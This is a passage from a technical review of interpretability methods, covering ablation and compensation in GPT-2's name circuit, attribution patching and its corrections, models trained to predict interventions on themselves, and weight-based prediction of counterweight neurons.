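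The error is reversed for the heads that detect the repeated name. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads rank among the top 26 in the working model. In the corrupted model, their effects are close to zero and they rank between 19th and 139th, because their output is useful only if later heads are also reading the clean prompt. Neither ranking recovers the whole circuit that Wang and colleagues found by removing groups of heads.

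Larger groups interact as well. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with those from the three-name sentence lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 circuit heads lowered it by 4.75, with a larger drop on 860 of the 1,000 sentences. If the clean logit difference on these sentences is about 3.56, as it was for Wang and colleagues, then replacing all the heads leaves the two names with nearly equal logits, while replacing only the circuit heads gives the wrong name the higher logit.

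Replacing only the 118 heads outside the circuit caused a loss of 1.44. The two separate losses add up to 6.19, which is 2.52 more than the joint loss of 3.68 (the figures don't match exactly because of rounding). So the outside heads push towards the right name when the circuit is intact and towards the wrong one when it is replaced. The usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside it, so it would measure only the 1.44 loss.

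Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured interactions between particular heads, as the damage from removing both minus the sum of the damage from removing each alone. The sign is the reverse of that in the four-run formula, so a positive value means that each head matters more when the other is missing. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that supplies it with information about the repetition had negative values, down to −0.503. This is the AND pattern, since the two heads form a chain and removing the second adds little damage once the first is gone.

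Four of the backup heads behave much like name movers, but removing the name movers changes the effects of three of them, L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10, by at most 0.02. A head can therefore do the same job as the name movers without compensating for their loss. The effect of the fourth, L10H6, rises by 0.10. Among the other backup heads, the clearest gain is in L10H2, whose effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, while that of L11H2 goes from −0.36 to +0.24, switching from harming the right answer to supporting it.

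### The cost of testing combinations

Testing every combination of parts would reveal every interaction, but $n$ parts have $2^n$ combinations. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, and its 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) tested all 1,024 combinations for a set of ten heads on the name task.

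Testing only pairs of parts can miss effects that involve three or more. If any one of three parts is enough for a task, removing one or two does no harm, and the damage appears only when all three are removed. Aghilar and colleagues give an example for the opposite procedure, which restores parts one by one. Three inputs are each 0 or 1 at random, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Restoring one or two inputs gives no information about the output, but restoring all three determines it. In this case, standard scores for pairs of inputs are either zero or misleading.

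They instead report the range of each head's improvement to the prediction across all combinations of the other heads. For L9H6, another name mover, the lowest value is negative, so the head makes the prediction worse in at least one combination.

Gong and colleagues avoid most of the cost by removing one chosen set $S$, here the three name movers, and computing how the effect of each other head $u$ changes:

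$$\text{change in effect of } u = \big[z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big] - \big[z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\big] ,$$

where $z_A$ is the vector of logits after ablating the set $A$. This treats $S$ as a single part and computes its interaction with $u$. The result equals the sum of all the interactions that link $u$ to any member or members of $S$. For three name movers that is seven terms, three for pairs, three for triples and one for all four heads together. For 141 candidate heads, the method needs 284 evaluations instead of separate ones for every combination.

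Gong and colleagues found that zeroing the name movers on their sentences reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Zeroing them together with the eight documented backups reduced it by 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. Zeroing the name movers alone raised the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, but it raised the contribution of all the other remaining heads slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39. When the researchers held the backups at their clean outputs so that they couldn't change, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

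Gong and colleagues' ranking separates backups from other heads well overall, but its top eight includes only four of the eight documented backups. That agrees with the finding that some documented backups hardly gain importance, although the two studies differ in replacement value and in how they score the output. Beyond the name movers, Gong and colleagues tested whether a head's growth in importance predicts how much of the repair it accounts for. The prediction was in the right direction in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

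The ranking also gets worse if the removed set contains irrelevant heads. Adding one irrelevant head to the three name movers lowered the probability of ranking a backup above another head from 0.94 to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

A search for a backup circuit can also find nothing. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) located a circuit in each of four models for the distinction between living and non-living things, removed it, and searched the remaining connections for a replacement. It found no compact one. However, the search started from gradient-based scores saved from the intact model, which can miss a backup that is inactive until the circuit is removed. A search for a compact circuit would also miss a backup spread across many parts.

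### Several circuits for one task

Researchers searching for a circuit usually find one set of parts and call it *the* circuit for the task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-2 has other circuits for the same task. They represented the model as a graph of about 32,500 connections, each carrying one part's output to a later part. They used an optimizer to choose a small set of connections that solves the name task when all the others are set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections.

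This produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each with 100% accuracy. They share 96 connections, or 4.1% of those used by either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is very small but above chance. Over 20 such searches, the circuits averaged about 930 connections and 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

Those 11 connections alone still reach over 90% accuracy. Three of them reach 86.7%, forming a single path from the input through the first MLP layer and L10H7 to the output. L10H7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. In this stripped-down network, it receives no information about where to attend, so it probably attends equally everywhere. It would then lower the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once. If so, the path solves the task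 by counting names, whereas in the intact model the same head lowers the logit of the right answer.

Removing any one of the three connections from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowers it to about 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two names. The connections form one chain, so cutting any one of them blocks it. The drop after a second cut must therefore involve other routes through the same parts.

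Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has many valid circuits, all active in normal operation rather than held as backups. Their experiments support the claim that many small sets of connections are sufficient for the task, but are weaker evidence that the intact model uses all of them. Zeroing 96% of the connections creates states unlike any in normal operation, and a circuit passes the test just by ranking one name above another. Circuits varied less under a stricter test. With another search method, the least similar pair of name-task circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when the search optimized only for the right answer, and 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

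Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text. They used common tokens for some searches and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core that most token groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

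Chen and colleagues penalized overlap between searches, so their results show how different working circuits can be. Makou and colleagues used no such penalty, and three of their searches on the same kind of token still gave different circuits, so one run is not enough to identify which connections belong to the core. They suggest running the search several times and keeping only the connections that most runs select.

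## Predicting the effect without running the ablation

Each ablation needs its own run of the network, so a large model has too many parts to test every one, let alone their combinations. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Ablating each of them once would take a month at a thousand runs per second. Researchers therefore estimate most of the effects and run only the ablations that look important.

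### Slope times change

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of an unfinished project from Anthropic, replaces the separate runs with a single calculation. Let $M(a)$ be the quantity of interest, such as a logit difference, as a function of one activation $a$, with everything downstream computed as usual. An ablation changes $a$ by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small, the curve is nearly straight over that distance, so

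$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \;\approx\; \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta ,$$

the slope times the change. A single backward pass computes the slope for every activation in the network at once. One run on the clean input and one on the second input supply the changes, so three passes are enough to estimate every possible patch. Zero ablation doesn't need the second run, because $\delta$ is simply $-a$. Nanda calculates that patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would cost about 30,000 times as much as this estimate.

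Suppose $M(a) = 4a - a^2$. The slope is $4 - 2a$, and the second derivative is −2 everywhere. A second-order correction adds half the second derivative times the squared change.

| Change in $a$ | Slope at the start | First-order estimate | Second-order correction | Corrected estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 2 | −2 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| 0 to 1 | 4 | +4 | −1 | +3 | +3 |

The corrected estimate is exact because this function has no third-order term. The uncorrected estimate is too high by 1 in both rows because the curve bends downwards and so lies below its tangent. The estimate therefore understates the loss from removing the activation and overstates the gain from adding it.

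$M$ can be any later activation, not only the network's output. If $M$ is $u_2$ in the four-neuron network, the estimate misses all of the compensation, because $u_2$ is off in the clean run and its slope there is 0.

A backward pass gives the influence of every activation on one chosen quantity. Estimating the influence of one activation on every later quantity takes a forward calculation at least as long as the ablated run. The method therefore saves a lot of computation when estimating how many different ablations affect the output, but none when estimating all the internal effects of one ablation.

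The estimate is linear, so the estimates for separate parts of a state add up to the estimate for the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use this property to explain why patching a single learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole state. If the direction changes the output by 3 and the whole state changes it by 2, then to first order the rest of the state changes it by −1. So a larger effect from one direction is not better evidence that the direction carries the concept. Real effects differ from this sum because of the interactions described in the previous section.

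### Early tests

Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared estimates with true patching effects for the connections in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects, and the best-fitting line suggested that they were about twice as large as they should be. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation from its clean to its corrupted value in the worst cases, the output followed a curve that bent downwards, as in the second row of the table.

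Even so, ranking connections by these estimates recovered circuits that researchers had previously found by hand, and on two of three tasks it did better than ACDC, a search that patches connections one at a time. Ranking can work without accurate effect sizes because a search only needs the important connections near the top of the list. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard.

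They also describe a case in which the method can't work. Researchers often measure damage with the KL divergence between the clean and the ablated predictions. This is 0 in the clean run and can never be negative, so the clean run is a minimum, where every slope is 0. Every estimate is then 0, however much damage the ablations would do.

### Two ways to miss an important part

Kramár and colleagues studied the errors in these estimates on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They recommend ranking all parts by estimated effect, then patching the top ones to measure their actual effects. This catches overestimates, but it misses parts whose estimates are so low that they are never patched. They traced these underestimates to two causes.

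The first is *saturated attention*. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the first one's score exceeds the second's by $s$. The first position receives a $1/(1+e^{-s})$ share of the attention. At $s = 8$ the share is 0.9997 and its slope with respect to $s$ is only 0.0003. If patching moves $s$ to −8, a linear estimate from that slope gives a fall of 0.005 in the share, but the actual fall is 0.999.

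Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention shares exactly with the patched query or key. They then multiply the change in the shares by the slope of the output with respect to the shares, which still treats the rest of the network as linear. Doing this for all the queries and keys together takes less compute than two ordinary runs.

The second cause is *cancellation*, which occurs when compensation is strong. Suppose ablating a part has a direct effect of −2.0 and an indirect effect of +1.8, for a total of −0.2. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but overestimates the indirect effect as +2.0, the estimated total is zero and the part appears to have no effect.

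Their remedy, *GradDrop*, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the part is in layer 1 of a four-layer network and all of its indirect effect runs through layer 3. Blocking layer 3 gives an estimate of −2.0, and blocking any other layer gives 0, so the GradDrop score is 2.0/3, or about 0.67. That is more than three times the true size of 0.2, but it ranks the part high enough to be checked with a real ablation.

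In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the estimates for three badly missed neurons. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with a direct effect. This fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Averaging over many prompts also reduces the problem, because exact cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

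AtP\*, which includes both remedies, can still miss parts. To find out how large a missed effect could be, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the parts that AtP\* didn't rank near the top. For each part, they compare the average effect of the subsets with and without it, and derive an upper limit on its effect. This assumes that effects roughly add up, so the limit is less reliable when parts interact strongly. They tested only activations taken from real inputs, not zero or mean ablation.

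### The bend is downstream

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give a formula for the error of the first-order estimate:

$$\text{error} \;=\; \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta \;+\; \text{remainder}, \qquad |\text{remainder}| \le \tfrac{L}{6}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^3 .$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation, and $L$ bounds how fast those second derivatives change between the original activation and zero. The first term is the correction from the worked example. For an activation with thousands of entries, $H$ has millions, but the formula needs only the product $H\delta$. Differentiating $\nabla M \cdot \delta$ once more gives that product, and the whole calculation takes about three times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

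Correcting the estimates requires the curvature of the entire network downstream of the activation. The curvature of the neuron's own activation function is easy to compute but is a poor substitute. Zhang and Wang compared the two in three model families and found that the downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, with a correlation of 0.04 between them. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

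To find untrustworthy estimates without running any ablation, they divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla M \cdot \delta|} .$$

In the first row of the table, this *reliability score* is 1/2, and the estimate is wrong by half its own size. On 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, a score above 0.3 identified 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, 40% of all components scored above 0.3, and only 36% of those had estimates that far off. The score separated good estimates from bad ones much better after excluding the quarter of components with the smallest activation changes. On the name task in GPT-2, correcting only the high-scoring components achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

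L4H11, a previous token head in GPT-2's name circuit, has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of all heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174, which ranks the head 27th. The second-order correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Both are still too low, but the head would now be included in a circuit of about 26 heads.

### Taking several steps

A correction based on the curvature at the starting point can make the prediction less accurate when the activation changes a lot. Zhang and Wang therefore split the change into $K$ equal steps and recompute the slope and curvature at the start of each. Their bound on the remainder is proportional to $1/K^2$, so five steps make it 25 times smaller. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

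| Model and task | First-order estimate | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

On the name task, five steps removed most of the error in three of the four models. In Pythia-410M, one step more than doubled the error, and five steps brought it only slightly below the original. On factual prompts, five steps still left errors of 41 to 57%.

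Too few steps probably don't explain all of that error. Zhang and Wang also tested *integrated gradients*, which averages the slope along the path from the old activation to the new one without computing curvature. With enough steps, this average times the change in activation must equal the true effect. If the shape of the curve were the only problem, the error should have shrunk as steps were added, but in Pythia-410M the error on the name task was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35.

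These are the hardest cases, since they cover only the five most important heads. The median error over all heads was 4.1% in Pythia-410M and 5.1% in GPT-2, and one second-order step reduced it to 1.1% and 1.3%. For a whole residual stream, the median was 45% and 42%, and the correction reduced it to about 14%. This agrees with Nanda's early impression that large activations are harder to predict.

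The corrections also work for zero ablation. On the name task in GPT-2, the median prediction error was 13.2% for zero ablation and 4.9% for resample ablation, and one second-order step reduced these to 2.2% and 0.9%. In Pythia-410M, though, the median error was lower for zero ablation than for resample ablation.

A single second-order step can't account for a neuron that is off at the clean activation but turns on as the activation is reduced to zero. In the four-neuron network, the output is a straight line around the clean value of $h_1$, so the second derivative and the correction are both 0. The reliability score is also 0, the best possible score, even though the first-order estimate is four times too large. Taking several steps gives a better estimate because the later steps start below $h_1 = 1.5$, where $u_2$ is on and the slope of the output has dropped from 1 to 0.

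| Number of steps | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect of zeroing $h_1$ | −2 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

The curvature is 0 at each of these starting points, so all the improvement comes from recomputing the slope. The error formula assumes a smooth network, so it doesn't cover the sharp corner of a ReLU. Most current language models use smooth activation functions, but a neuron deep in the flat part of such a function poses nearly the same problem.

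Recomputing the slope along the way loses some of the speed, because each component follows its own path and needs its own intermediate runs. On Llama 3.1 8B, integrated gradients with ten steps for every head would take about 25 GPU-days per task. A single second-order step took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models, a speed Zhang and Wang achieve by calculating the corrections for all components together. If that calculation shifts all the components at once, each correction also includes the component's interactions with the others, which ablating it alone wouldn't involve.

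Zhang and Wang tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, mostly with prompts that differed in a single token, and estimated the effect of only one component at a time.

### Correcting estimates with a few real ablations

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, the remaining errors of many components have the same sign. A small sample of real patches can therefore correct the estimates for all the other components.

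Their method patches 256 neurons per layer. Some are the neurons with the largest estimated effects, and the rest are a sample that covers both large and small estimates. The method subtracts the estimated effect from the measured effect for each neuron in the sample, then adds the median of these errors to the estimate of every neuron it didn't patch.

The median matters because a few errors are very large. Suppose five sampled errors are −0.04, −0.03, −0.03, −0.02 and +0.5. Their median is −0.03, which is close to four of the five. Their mean is +0.076, which would push most estimates in the wrong direction. The median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task that Zhang and colleagues tested.

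In Gemma 2 9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, correcting the estimates with the median error from a representative sample of neurons lowered the average error by 17 to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, where the 256 neurons are about 1% of a layer, the reduction was 14 to 18%. The sample has to be representative, because correcting the other neurons with the median error from those with the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of the nine settings.

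A component's error also tends to recur from prompt to prompt, so corrections learned on some prompts can carry over to new ones. On factual prompts, these corrections reduced the error in the components' average effects by 75 to 79% without any patching of the new prompts. But on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, they increased the error by 52%, probably because the components the researchers chose to measure were not typical.

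### Language models that predict interventions on themselves

A different approach is to train a model to state what an intervention would do. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025.

The prompts came from CounterFact, the collection of factual statements that McGrath and colleagues used. For "Paris is the capital of", the researchers took the activation at one word from a run on "Rome is the capital of" and inserted it into the Paris run. They patched a quarter of the layers at a time, using the average activation over those layers. Then they trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to say whether the patch would change the next word and, if so, to what. The copy received the prompt, the patched position and layers, and the inserted vector, which took the place of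 a word in its input.

| Model that makes the prediction | Both parts correct | Changed or unchanged (F1 score) | Correct word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 80.2 | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 73.9 | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 24.4 | 18.8% |

All three models made predictions about the original Qwen3-8B. The researchers balanced the test so that the patch changed the output in half of the cases. The F1 score measures how well a model separated these cases from the rest, and 100 is perfect. A model that knew the original word and always answered "unchanged" could get about half of the answers completely right, so 64.0% is less impressive than it looks next to 5.0%.

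The trained models predicted only the next word, not the logits, the size of the effect, or what happened in the later layers, so their answers contain no information about compensation. The patches also came from real inputs and covered a quarter of the network at a time, whereas the experiments in earlier sections removed single heads or set one number to zero. The method doesn't save computation on an individual patch, because the trained copy has to process the prompt and write an answer, which takes at least as much computation as running the patched model once.

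Li and colleagues interpret the ten-point lead of Qwen3-8B over Llama as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model can explain its own computation better than another model can. A simpler explanation, from *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), is that a model already works with vectors in its own format, while a different model first has to learn to translate them.

Other results from Li and colleagues fit that explanation. In a separate task, they trained models to describe what activates a given direction inside Llama 3.1 8B. The closely related Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse, but it improved considerably when they first trained a map between its activations and those of Llama 3.1 8B.

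A correct prediction also doesn't prove that the model used the internal state it was describing. Tang, Kim and colleagues tested this on a simpler task in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026). They trained models to report one of their own internal quantities, such as the activation of a particular neuron at a particular word.

If the neuron is active on French text, the model could report a high value because it recognizes French, without reading the neuron. Tang and colleagues call this *causal bypass*. To detect it, they set the neuron to a different value and checked whether the report changed to match.

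After ordinary training, Llama 3.2 1B's reports closely matched the true values on unmodified runs. When the researchers overwrote the activations, the match mostly disappeared, except for signals in early layers at words close to the question, where the correlation reached 0.86 for neurons in layer 2. The model had mostly based its reports on other information that correlated with the neuron's activation.

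Tang and colleagues then changed part of the training, overwriting the activation with a random value and rewarding the model for reporting it, so clues from the text no longer helped. After this change, the model's reports followed the inserted values much better, especially in the middle layers, and remained accurate on unmodified runs. The benefit was larger on unfamiliar material such as Bengali text.

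Tang and colleagues didn't test predictions of what a patch would do, so their result doesn't show that the trained Qwen3-8B ignores the vector it receives. But it does mean that accuracy on ordinary test cases can't show whether the model uses the vector. A direct test would give the model a different vector with the same prompt and check whether its prediction changes as the real patched output does.

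The reports also generalized to words at new positions in the text, but not to neurons or layers that were not included in training. Covering more of the network required more training data.

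## Predicting compensation from the weights

All the estimates in the previous section require running the network on a prompt. Ahmad and colleagues use only the trained weights to rank later parts of the network by how strongly they will respond to ablating a given neuron. They argue that this works because compensation is a fixed property of the network that already operates in every ordinary run, and ablation only makes it measurable.

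### The task and the core neurons

Their experiments used four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Each prompt gives a short factual statement, asks whether it is true or false, and ends with "Answer:", so the model's next word is its answer. The true statements are well-known facts, and the researchers made a false partner for each by swapping in another attribute of the same type. For example, they might change "baseball" to "basketball" in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of baseball". For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it classified both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

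The score is the *verdict margin*, the average logit of the right answer's spellings ("True", "true" and so on) minus the average logit of the wrong answer's spellings.

The researchers multiplied each unit's output weights by the unembedding matrix and chose as candidates the units whose most promoted or suppressed tokens include words about truth or falsity. Most of the candidates are MLP neurons, and the rest are directions in the outputs of attention heads and MLP layers. The researchers then tested which candidates reliably support the verdict on both true and false statements. This left one neuron in Llama, which promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false", and two neurons in each of the other models. They call these neurons the *core*.

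Swapping the core's activations between the two statements of a pair lowered the combined margin by 52.7% in Llama, from 7.78 to 3.67, and by up to 56.6% in the other models. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the core carries more than half of the verdict. However, a swap inserts the opposite signal as well as removing the original one. If the margin changes linearly with the signal, removal alone would leave Llama's margin at about 5.7, a loss of roughly a quarter.

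### A scale for ablations

Setting a neuron to 0 is a drastic change if it normally sits at 6 and a small one if it normally sits at 1. Ahmad and colleagues therefore measure every replacement value against the two values that the neuron takes on a matched pair of prompts. If $a$ is its activation on the prompt and $a'$ its activation on the partner, the *dose* of a replacement $v$ is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a .$$

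Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$.

| Replacement on the true statement | Dose | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | The clean value |
| 4 | 0 | The pair's mean, which carries no sign of which statement the model read |
| 2 | −1 | The partner's value |
| 0 | −2 | Past the partner's value |

The name is slightly confusing, because a dose of +1 leaves the network untouched and lower doses intervene more.

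On the false statement, the clean value is 2 and the partner's value is 6, so $\Delta = 4$ and zero has a dose of +2. Zeroing this neuron therefore pushes it past the opposite signal on the true statement but strengthens the correct signal on the false one. Any constant replacement has opposite doses on the two statements, so a constant can remove the difference between them, but reversing it requires a separate value for each.

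The dose also depends on how far apart the two activations are. If they are 5 and 4, zero ablation has a dose of −9 on the first statement. Mean ablation has an average dose of 0 when the reference texts contain equal numbers of true and false statements, but its dose on individual pairs reached a magnitude of 5.1. Resample ablation with task-matched texts has a dose near +1 when the random text has the same truth value and near −1 when it has the opposite one. The dose of each method therefore varies from prompt to prompt.

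### Measuring a later unit in the ablated run

To see how a later unit responds, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another. At a dose of 0.5, the example neuron takes the value 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, and the steps are:

1. Run the true statement with the core neuron held at 5 and compute the verdict margin.
2. Run the false statement with the core neuron held at 3 and record the later unit's activation.
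3. Run the true statement again with the core neuron at 5, overwrite the later unit with the recorded activation, and compute the margin.
4. Subtract the margin in step 3 from the margin in step 1.

The result is the later unit's contribution $E$, which is positive if the unit moves the output toward the right verdict in that run and negative if it moves the output away. The core has the same value in steps 1 and 3, so its direct effect on the output cancels. Everything after the later unit recomputes as usual, so $E$ is a total effect.

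If a later unit simply reads the core, its contribution changes along a straight line. Let its activation be $s + g\,a_c$, where $a_c$ is the core's activation, $g$ a fixed number and $s$ whatever the unit gets from elsewhere. Let each unit of activation add $w$ to the margin. In the example, the core's values on the two statements differ by $4\lambda$, so

$$E(\lambda) = w(s - s') + 4wg\,\lambda = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda ,$$

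where $s'$ is the value of $s$ on the partner. The constant, *own*, is the information about truth that reaches the unit by other routes, and the slope $\gamma$ is its coupling to the core. With some invented values:

| Unit | own | $\gamma$ | $E$ in the clean run | $E$ at dose 0 | $E$ at dose −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
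| C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Unit A is a *relay*. It passes the core's signal on, so it contributes less when that signal weakens. Units B and C are *counterweights*, which push against the core's signal. Their contribution to the right verdict rises as the signal weakens, and that rise would count as compensation in an ablation study. Each unit's contribution rises by 1 between the clean run and dose 0.

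The slope alone doesn't distinguish more support from less opposition, the two cases that the name-copying heads illustrated. When the core's signal is removed, B opposes the verdict less. C contributes nothing in the clean run because its opposition to the core exactly cancels its own support for the verdict, so it looks like a backup that switches on when the signal is removed, although it never does. A neuron in layer 24 of Mistral behaves similarly, with an own value of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. Its fitted contribution is almost zero in the clean run and about 0.1 once the core's signal is gone.

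### The response in four models

The next table gives one counterweight per model, with its contribution in logits summed over the true and the false statement.

| Model | Layer of the neuron | Clean run | Dose −1 | Dose −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 23 | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 | −2.1 | +1.1 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27 | −5.7 | −1.0 | +8.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | −1.5 | +0.1 | +3.2 |

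All four neurons oppose the correct verdict in the clean run. Their fitted own values are also negative, so they would still oppose it with the core's signal removed. They start to support it only when the core pushes toward the wrong verdict. In Gemma, this neuron alone made up for 17% of the margin lost at dose −1 on true statements and 25% on false ones, while the Llama neuron made up for very little.

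Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line for 81 later units at doses of +1, 0 and −1, with separate own values for true and false statements but a single slope. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 units, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. A unit can pass this test even if its response is curved, because the test checks only the slope. Of the other 13 units, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the threshold.

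They then ran doses of +0.5 and −0.5, which they had not used in the fit. The lines predicted these results with an $R^2$, the share of variance explained, of 0.65 in Mistral, 0.80 in Gemma, 0.90 in Qwen and 0.91 in Llama. With a single own value for both kinds of statement, the $R^2$ in Mistral was −0.41, worse than predicting each unit's average.

Since these doses lie between the fitted ones, a good prediction shows only that the response is smooth. Adding a quadratic term to the straight line reduced the sum of squared errors, measured in units of the measurement noise, from 7,501 to 1,188 over 324 results. The bend is real but small, and including it changed the slopes by less than their standard errors. A unit that stayed flat until some threshold and then rose would normally show a much stronger bend, as $u_2$ in the four-neuron network does.

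The lines do not describe the responses well outside the natural range. Past dose −1, where the core's values are more extreme than the partner's, most responses level off and only ten of the 68 units stay on their lines. This limits how far the law applies to ordinary ablations, because the doses in zero and mean ablation are often outside this range.

The researchers also checked whether the response depends on swapping the core. They trained a perturbation of many activations to reverse the verdict, but this fully worked only in Qwen. Of 31 units that were inactive or opposed the verdict in the clean run, 15 came to support it on both kinds of statement under the swap, under the trained perturbation, and under the two combined.

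### Reading the coupling from the weights

A neuron writes to the residual stream along a fixed vector, and a later neuron reads the stream through fixed vectors of its own. If the two are perpendicular, the later neuron gets nothing directly from the earlier one. Ahmad and colleagues take the largest absolute cosine $c$ between the core's writing vector and the later unit's reading vectors, then compare it with the same quantity for 2,000 random readers in the same layer:

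$$z = \frac{c - \text{average for random readers}}{\text{standard deviation for random readers}} .$$

If random readers average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a unit with a cosine of 0.30 scores 14.

The rank correlation between this score and the size of the slope was 0.55 in Llama, 0.73 in Mistral and 0.82 in both Gemma and Qwen. In Gemma, the unit with the highest score, 34.3, also had the steepest slope. But the score can be wrong about individual units. In Llama, the unit with the highest score, 7.0, had a slope of −0.009, while a unit with a score of only 0.5 had a steeper slope of −0.011. The score covers only what a unit reads directly, so it leaves out any influence that travels through attention patterns or intermediate layers.

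The score also can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay, because it uses absolute values. In Mistral, a relay neuron with a slope of +0.042 has a score of 14.5, and a counterweight neuron with a slope of −0.208 has a score of 14.3. Someone with only the weights could list the units likely to respond most but couldn't tell whether their responses would limit the damage or add to it.

It is also somewhat unclear what the score predicts, because it correlates with a unit's contribution in the clean run (0.68 to 0.86) about as strongly as with the slope. That contribution is own plus $\gamma$, so it is hard to separate from the slope. When Ahmad and colleagues refitted the slopes without the clean run, the correlations were 0.43 to 0.83. They claim only that the weights can be used to predict how strongly a unit is coupled to the core.

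### Normalization and the name circuit

The researchers audited one prominent counterweight in each of three models and found that changes in the final normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in any audited case. Rescaling by a factor $f$ changes a unit's contribution by at most $(f-1)$ times its clean value. The Qwen counterweight had a clean contribution of −2.86 on true statements, and the factor at dose −7 was 0.89. Rescaling therefore accounts for $(0.89 - 1) \times (-2.86) = 0.31$ of a total change of 6.94, which is 4.5%. In half the audited cases, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the observed change.

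Ahmad and colleagues ran a second test on the name circuit of GPT-2 small because other researchers had already chosen the task and the heads. They took two of the three name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core and swapped their outputs between sentences in which the two names had traded places. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where this swap can affect them. Seven of them follow the law, and all seven are counterweights.

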